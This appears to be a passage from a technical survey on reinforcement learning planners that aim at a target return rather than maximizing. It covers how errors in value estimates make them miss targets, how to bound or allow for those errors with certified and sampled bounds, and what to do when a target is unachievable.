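Constrained agents need both kinds of accuracy because they maximize a reward and compare a cost with a limit. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard method to estimate the reward and a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost.

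Benchmark results show that a method's ability to maximize return can differ widely from its ability to hit a target return. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several descendants of the Decision Transformer, a network that takes a desired return as input, on nine sets of recorded data from three simulated robots. Scores were scaled so that 100 is roughly an expert's performance. For each method, they requested returns across the whole scale, ran 30 episodes per request, and measured the root-mean-square gap between the requested and achieved scores.

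| Method | Sum of best scores over nine datasets | Average gap from the requested score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 685 | 21.4 |
| QT | 809 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 812 | 32.8 |
| Yang and Zhang's method | 857 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS also push the network towards actions with high estimated values. This gave them the best scores of all the older methods, but they also missed the requested returns by the most, because they produced high returns whatever the request. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, most methods behaved almost the same for every request.

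Yang and Zhang's own method uses estimated values only to keep policies in order, because values learned from a fixed dataset are often wrong in scale. It raises or lowers the requested return slightly and penalizes the network if the estimated value of its action moves the wrong way. Hitting a target still takes accurate magnitudes, but the network learns these by imitating recorded episodes labelled with the returns they achieved. A planner that has only its own estimated values has no other source for the scale.

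### Asking for more than there is

*Return-conditioned* policies learn from recorded episodes to produce a requested return. They have no explicit estimate of the achievable set, so they can't distinguish requests that are unattainable from those that only seem so. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a request far above any return in the data requires the network to extrapolate, and its training doesn't determine what it will do. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that the Decision Transformer's returns don't match its targets, even though it subtracts rewards from the target as they arrive.

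Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, removed the best episodes from the data for two simulated robots. The Decision Transformer then often strayed from the requested return in the range of returns with little data. Their system, Doctor, generates many candidate actions for requests near the target, estimates the value of each, and takes the one whose value is closest to the target. Its returns were closer to the request than those of the other methods, including for requests close to or above the return of the best remaining episode. Without this value check, Doctor's average error rose from 16.2 to 26.2 on HalfCheetah and from 12.0 to 28.6 on a walking robot. On a hopping robot it rose only from 10.4 to 12.9, which is within the noise.

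Low requests can fail too. Pei and colleagues show one episode for each of three requests in a maze where the agent earns more the closer it stays to a goal. Doctor's return was 80.2 for a request of 80, 46.9 for a request of 40, and 37.8 for a request of 10. Three episodes are weak evidence, but an agent that can't reduce the reward it has already collected would be expected to overshoot low requests in this way.

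If the target lies above the values of all candidates, Doctor's rule picks the candidate with the highest value, so the system maximizes. Yang and Zhang prove that their method's policy similarly approaches the value-maximizing one as the requested return grows without limit. Both papers treat this as an advantage because standard benchmarks reward high returns, but it is a hazard for a user who wanted moderation. An agent whose values are too low will treat even an ordinary request as out of reach and maximize, as the shopper with the halved values did.

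DηN, from *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), is the recent agent most similar to the 2023 agents. It subtracts each reward from the remaining target and tries to bring every episode's return as close to the target as possible, whereas an aspiration-based planner only tries to match the target on average. On a small deterministic grid, it came close to every requested discounted return, for example averaging 6.95 for a target of 7 and −7.87 for a target of −8.

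The harder test was the video game Pong, shortened to 25 seconds, where the return is the agent's points minus its opponent's, with discounting:

| Requested return | Average return |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 0 | −0.23 |
| −2 | −2.06 |
| −4 | −3.97 |

DηN could lose by almost any requested margin, but it couldn't win by 4. The paper attributes this to a lack of training data with returns near 4, which is a plausible guess. Scoring points against an opponent takes skill, so such episodes are rare until the agent is good.

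Two other experiments with DηN show errors in both directions. In the first, the agent had to collect a minimum amount of reward on a grid and finish as quickly as possible. When the minimum was 1, it collected 1.41 and took 11.6 steps on average, where the best policy needs at most 8. The paper attributed this to the agent overestimating its risk of falling short. To test this, the experimenters made the penalty for a shortfall ten times as large, which should hardly matter to an agent with accurate estimates. DηN became much more cautious, like the pessimist in the ten-round model, and collected 3.38. Even when the minimum was 0, which it could meet in 5 steps without collecting anything, it took 12.1 steps on average and collected 1.73.

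In the second experiment, on avoiding bad outcomes, the agent was too optimistic and collected nothing in some episodes. Errors in its estimates probably made every action look certain to reach the threshold, so it moved at random. Because of discounting, the remaining target grows with every step that brings no reward, and after enough random moves the threshold became unreachable.

There is less evidence for targets with several components. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds gaps between the requested and actual totals when a Decision Transformer is given both a desired reward and a desired cost. Assuming almost no chance in the environment, which isn't true of the bus ride, it proves that the gap consists mainly of a small bias and a random error that averages out to zero. The random error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data but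 grows with the square of the episode's length.

Some planners also generate their own targets, such as an intermediate state on the way to a distant goal. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most such planners accept the states they generate, including states they can never reach, and behave erratically when pursuing them. Several kinds of planner performed better when given a separately trained network that estimates whether a target is feasible, which lets the planner reject infeasible ones.

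## How can errors in the achievable set be bounded or allowed for?

A planner with imperfect values can still guarantee a result for its expected total if there is a known bound on its errors, but it must either loosen the guarantee or aim at a smaller target. The bound below on how far the total can miss the target is a short derivation from the proof that tracing works, not a published result.

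### How errors add up

Let V̂ᵢ(s) and Q̂ᵢ(s, a) be the values that the planner has stored for reference policy i, right or wrong, and let P be the true transition probabilities. The Bellman residual of an action is the gap between its stored value and what the action leads to on average:

bᵢ(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + V̂ᵢ(s′) ) − Q̂ᵢ(s, a)

Suppose the planner holds the target e = Σᵢ λᵢ · Q̂ᵢ(s, a) after choosing action a, and traces it to Σᵢ λᵢ · V̂ᵢ(s′) in the next state. The step's Delta plus the new target then has the true average

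Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ λᵢ · V̂ᵢ(s′) ) = e + Σᵢ λᵢ · bᵢ(s, a)

When the values are correct, the last term is zero and the argument reduces to the original proof. When they are wrong, each step moves the expected total by a weighted average of the residuals. Choosing randomly between actions adds no error, because the planner sets the probabilities itself. The remaining target is zero at the end of the episode, so the expected total equals the original target plus the expected sum of these averages.

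If every residual is at most δ, so is every weighted average of residuals. The expected total over T steps therefore misses the target by at most Tδ, or by at most δ/(1−γ) with discounting. The same bounds hold when the planner shifts and shrinks a target set, because an error in a value moves the whole set by the same vector as its anchor point.

The bus that arrives with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3 provides a check:

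| Reference policy | Stored value after boarding | True average | Residual | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pack | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1/2 |
| Two packs | (4, 5) | (2, 3) | (−2, −2) | 1/4 |
| Premium pack | (2, 5) | (1, 3) | (−1, −2) | 1/4 |

The weighted average of the residuals is (−1.25, −1.5). Adding it to the target of (2.5, 4) gives (1.25, 2.5), the true expected total from the previous section. The general limit, Tδ, is much looser. The largest residual on either metric is 2 and the trip has two steps, so Tδ is 4, although the actual miss was at most 1.5. The limit counts an error in the second step, where the stored values are correct, and it uses the worst policy instead of the average.

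The bound holds under two conditions. First, the stored value of a state must equal the stored value of the action that the reference policy takes there, which the planner can ensure by storing only action values. Second, the target must lie inside the stored simplex at every step. The shopper who wanted 3.75 apples but had stored values of 1.5 and 3 for the two purchases broke the second condition and, as a result, became a maximizer.

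### Evaluation matters more than optimality

The residual doesn't depend on how well a reference policy performs. A mediocre policy with exact values has a residual of zero, and its only drawback is a smaller simplex. Poor values make the planner miss its target even when the policy is excellent. A learner can therefore stop improving its reference policies early and spend the remaining effort on evaluating them. Dumas's last two agents, for example, had settled on their final policies while their values were still too low.

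Separate evaluation also removes the bias from picking the largest of several noisy estimates. In the earlier example, every purchase yields three apples, but the largest of ten noisy estimates averages almost four. If the planner uses those estimates to pick a purchase and then evaluates it on new data, the new estimate averages three.

The shopper can estimate the residual from the same data. After each bus ride, they add the Delta to the stored value of the next state and subtract the stored value of boarding. For the one-pack policy, the result is +1 apple when the bus arrives and −2 when it doesn't. The results average zero if the bus arrives two times out of three, and −1 if it arrives one time out of three. After 20 rides the standard error is about 0.3 apples, so the mistake would be easy to see. A large model has too many state-action pairs to check them all this way, so the planner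 would have to assume that the unchecked pairs resemble the checked ones.

### Shrinking the target in advance

A planner that knows Tδ can restore the guarantee by eroding the target set, which means removing every point closer than Tδ to the edge. If the expected total then misses the smaller set by at most Tδ, it still lands in the original one. For a polytope this takes one subtraction per side. With errors measured separately on each metric, the side n · x ≤ b becomes

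n · x ≤ b − Tδ · Σⱼ |nⱼ|

Suppose the household knows the bus's probability to within one percentage point. No stored value at the market exceeds 6, so no residual exceeds 0.06, and Tδ is 0.12. The shopper should therefore aim for the square [2.37, 2.63] × [3.87, 4.13].

Erosion works only for small errors. The household's square disappears once Tδ exceeds 0.25, which happens when the probability is uncertain by more than about two percentage points. Estimating the probability that precisely, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,000 observed rides. Aiming at the centre of the square would actually tolerate an error of 5.5 points, which takes about 280 rides to establish. The two figures differ because the bound is loose, and the gap grows with the length of the episode. Over 1,000 steps, a tolerance of 0.25 allows a residual of only 0.00025 per step. Random errors partly cancel over so many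 steps, so the true miss may be far smaller, but a planner can't rely on this if its errors are all in the same direction.

### Which kind of approximation is safe

An approximation of the achievable set can still give a correct answer if it errs in the right direction, which depends on the question. An inner approximation contains only achievable points, so if any of them is in the target, some policy's expected return is in the target, even if the approximation leaves out most of the set. An outer approximation contains every achievable point, so if it lies entirely inside the target, every policy's expected return is in the target, even if the approximation also contains points that no policy achieves.

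| | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|
| It overlaps the target | Some policy lands in the target | Undecided |
| It doesn't overlap the target | Undecided | No policy lands in the target |
| It lies inside the target | Undecided on "every policy" | Every policy lands in the target |
| It sticks out of the target | Some policy misses the target | Undecided on "every policy" |

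A planner that has to hit a target needs an inner approximation, which reference simplices provide if their corners are correct. A safety check against an unknown user needs an outer approximation, as in the refinement method described earlier.

### Bounds that a solver can certify

Both kinds of approximation depend on solving one-reward problems correctly, but the usual solver, ordinary value iteration, can stop too early because it stops when a round barely changes the values. Suppose a shopper waits for a delivery of six apples that arrives in any given minute with probability 1/1,000. The expected total is 6. Starting from zero, each round closes a thousandth of the remaining gap, so after about 1,800 rounds the value changes by less than 0.001 per round. A solver that stops there returns about 5, and an outer approximation built on that value would exclude achievable points.

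Interval methods run a second calculation that starts above the answer. If it starts at 10, the two calculations bound the answer between 5.0 and 6.7 after 1,800 rounds, and give it to within 0.01 after 6,900. Quatmann and Katoen point to two newer variants, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration, that also return a result within a chosen distance of the true one. The optimistic variant guesses an upper value and checks whether another round lowers it in every state.

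Loops can stop an upper bound from converging to the true value. If the shopper may postpone a purchase for free, the value of waiting equals the value of the state itself, so an upper bound that starts at 10 never comes down. Merging the states among which the planner can circle forever into one state, with only the actions that leave the group, solves this. In an acyclic model, a single backward pass gives the exact values apart from rounding errors. Hartmanns warns in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* that rounding errors also affect the results of verification tools.

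These bounds also apply to several metrics. *Verification of multi-objective Markov models* (Quatmann, 2023) propagates the errors of approximate solvers into the final sets, so that the inner approximation stays inside the achievable set and the outer one still contains it. The implementation is part of Storm and handles models with millions of states. *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hartmanns, Quatmann and van Wijk, 2026) presents a newer implementation. In a comparison in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026), the newer implementation took 52 minutes on a racetrack model with 28 million states and exceeded the one-hour limit on one with 59 million.

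Errors can also come from mistakes in software or in the algorithms themselves. Van Wijk (2024), in *The State of Multi-Objective Model Checking*, found several mistakes in leading model checkers and fixed most of them. Van Wijk also found mistakes in published multi-objective algorithms while replicating them. One protection is a certificate, a by-product of the calculation that a simple separate program can check. *Certificates and witnesses for multi-objective queries in Markov decision processes* develops certificates for questions with several objectives.

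A simple certificate for an outer half-space assigns a number g(s) to every state, with zero at the end of the episode. If no action has a weighted Delta plus average next g above the g of its own state, then no policy can score more than g at the start, however g was found. For the shopper's score "apples minus euros", g can be zero everywhere. Staying, walking and buying one or two ordinary packs score 0, the bus scores −1 and the premium pack −3. No action scores above 0, so no plan gets apples for less than a euro each.

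### Bounds from simulation

Certified bounds require a program to visit every state, which is impossible for some models. D'Argenio and colleagues estimate the set by simulation. They represent a deterministic policy by a 32-bit number, and a hash of that number and the current state determines the policy's action. The program can therefore try thousands of policies without storing a table for any of them.

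The program runs each sampled policy many times and puts a confidence interval around its average on every metric, which gives a box for each policy. In the experiments, it divides a permitted 10% chance of error among all the intervals, so that the boxes are all correct together with probability at least 90%. It then takes the worst corner of each box, such as the fewest apples and the most euros, and forms the convex hull of these corners. With 90% confidence, this hull is an inner approximation of the achievable set.

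The best corners don't give an outer approximation in the same way, because the program may have missed a better policy. If it keeps sampling batches of policies forever, with each batch using a smaller share of the permitted error, it eventually tries every policy. The inner and outer approximations then form a confidence band around the whole Pareto front. The inner approximation is valid whenever the user interrupts the program, but the outer one is valid only in the limit.

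For practical use they compare three algorithms that work with a fixed number of simulation runs and give fewer runs to policies that look unpromising. The most successful one drops such policies in every round and replaces them with new ones. It gave the best result on 28 of the 37 test problems that had a single winner. Sampling 3,333 policies with few runs each usually gave better results than sampling 100 policies with many runs each. The final estimate always uses fresh runs, for the same reason that reference policies need separate evaluation.

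The next table compares the sampling algorithms with exhaustive tools on some of the 40 test problems. The last column gives the factor by which the inner approximation would have to grow to cover the true front, so 1 is perfect. Its ranges span all the settings tested.

| Problem | States | Exhaustive tool | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree, 2 metrics | 2,560 | 1 s | 1.5–13 s | 1.01–1.08 |
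| Fruit tree, 6 metrics | 317 | Over 1 hour | 10 s–8.4 min | 1.00–1.42 |
| Deep-sea treasure | 26 million | Over 1 hour | 2.5–28 s | 1.71–3.08 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6–13 s | 7.30–18.7 |
| Breakable bottles | 40.6 million | Over 1 hour | 10–28 s | 43.5–117 |
| Resource gathering | 3,460 | 0.1 s | Over 10 min | No result |

Sampling is fast on problems where exhaustive tools fail, but the quality of its results varies widely. It does well on the fruit tree problems, where most policies are close to the front. In larger problems, a random policy's expected return is rarely near a corner of the achievable set, and three runs that differed only in their random seed gave noticeably different sets.

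That weakness may matter less for a planner with a moderate target, which needs only d + 1 policies whose expected returns surround the target, not the corners of the achievable set. Such a planner can't use the worst corner of a box, because a target set has no better or worse direction, but it can erode the simplex. If each corner of the simplex is off by at most ε, each side moves inwards by at most ε, so every point deeper than ε inside the stored simplex is still achievable. The household's square comes closest to a side of the home triangle at its corner (2.25, 4.25), which is 0.11 away, so the whole square stays achievable if no corner of the triangle is off by more than 0.11.

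The intervals must also contain the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level. According to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2025), many tools use methods that fall short of this. For example, an accident with a probability of 1% has about a 74% chance of not occurring in 30 runs. The textbook formula then gives an interval of zero width at 0%, which misses the true value.

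### When the probabilities are uncertain

Certified bounds can't help if the model is wrong, as it was for the bus. Robust MDPs address this by replacing each set of transition probabilities with a range of possible ones and judging a policy by its worst case. Grand-Clément explains that this is efficient when the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state, or for each state-action pair. The Bellman recursion then still works, using the worst probabilities at every step. The resulting policy is cautious, since it has to withstand every probability being at its worst simultaneously.

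A planner with a target set could require the successors' targets to average to a point in the action's target for every probability in the range. Suppose the household believes the bus arrives with probability between 0.6 and 0.7. If the shopper always takes the bus and aims for 3.85 apples and 4.62 euros at the market, the expected total is between (2.31, 3.77) and (2.69, 4.23), which is inside the square throughout that range.

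If the probability could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, the shopper can take the bus on at most half of the trips, and has to buy a single ordinary pack after each ride. The other trips must then average 3.5 apples for 5.5 euros. This plan leaves the shopper fewer choices, but it meets the target as long as the true probability is in that range. A shopper who was sure the probability was between 0.6 and 0.7 would still miss the target badly if it were actually 1/3.

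Probabilities don't matter if the Delta plus the next target is the same for every successor, as it is when the planner subtracts what it has received from the target. In the earlier example of the neighbour's apples, subtraction hits the target whatever the probabilities, while rescaling hits it on average only if the planner has the right probabilities. If the model may be wrong, the planner therefore has a reason to subtract wherever the remaining target stays achievable, and to rescale only otherwise. Quatmann and Katoen cite verification work on several objectives with interval-valued probabilities, which seems the natural starting point for a robust planner with a target set.

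### When the target is out of reach

A planner's target may be unachievable because the user asked for too much or because something went wrong on the way. Research on safe robots addresses the same problem for safety constraints. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) has the robot get as much reward as possible without causing harm if some policy can avoid all harm, and otherwise minimize the worst harm along the way.

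The system learns to estimate the worst future harm after each action. A task policy proposes an action, and a second network, the filter, changes it as little as possible to keep the estimated harm below zero by a chosen margin. This margin serves the same purpose as eroding a target. If no action satisfies the condition, the same training loss trains the filter to prefer the action with the lowest estimated harm, so the robot doesn't need a separate emergency mode.

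In simulation, a humanoid robot with 29 joints walked while avoiding a protected region. It stayed safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. In another test, where it was pushed too hard to stay upright, it learned to fall away from the person it was protecting. Zhang and colleagues also ran the controllers on a real robot. They stress that the learned harm estimate is not a formal certificate. Their setting also assumes that each action has a predictable result, unlike in the bus example.

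When a safety constraint can't be met, choosing the least harmful policy is a reasonable fallback, but the equivalent for a target set, aiming for the nearest achievable point, is awkward. If the household asks for 1 apple for 5 euros, the nearest achievable point is about 1.86 apples for 4.66 euros. This point is on the edge of the achievable set, so to reach it the shopper would have to maximize euros spent minus 2.5 times apples, which means taking the bus for premium packs 93% of the time and otherwise staying at home. It would be safer to report the problem and ask for a new target, or to aim for a point further inside the set. The planner should also change the target only once, before the episode starts, because if it moves the target at every step, the returns no longer average to the chosen point.

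No experiment so far appears to have combined a target set with erosion, certified or statistical bounds, a robust model or a fallback for unachievable targets. Dima and colleagues give their planner the exact transition probabilities. Dumas trained separate agents for the two ends of the interval, which comes closest to separate evaluation, but he did not bound their errors.
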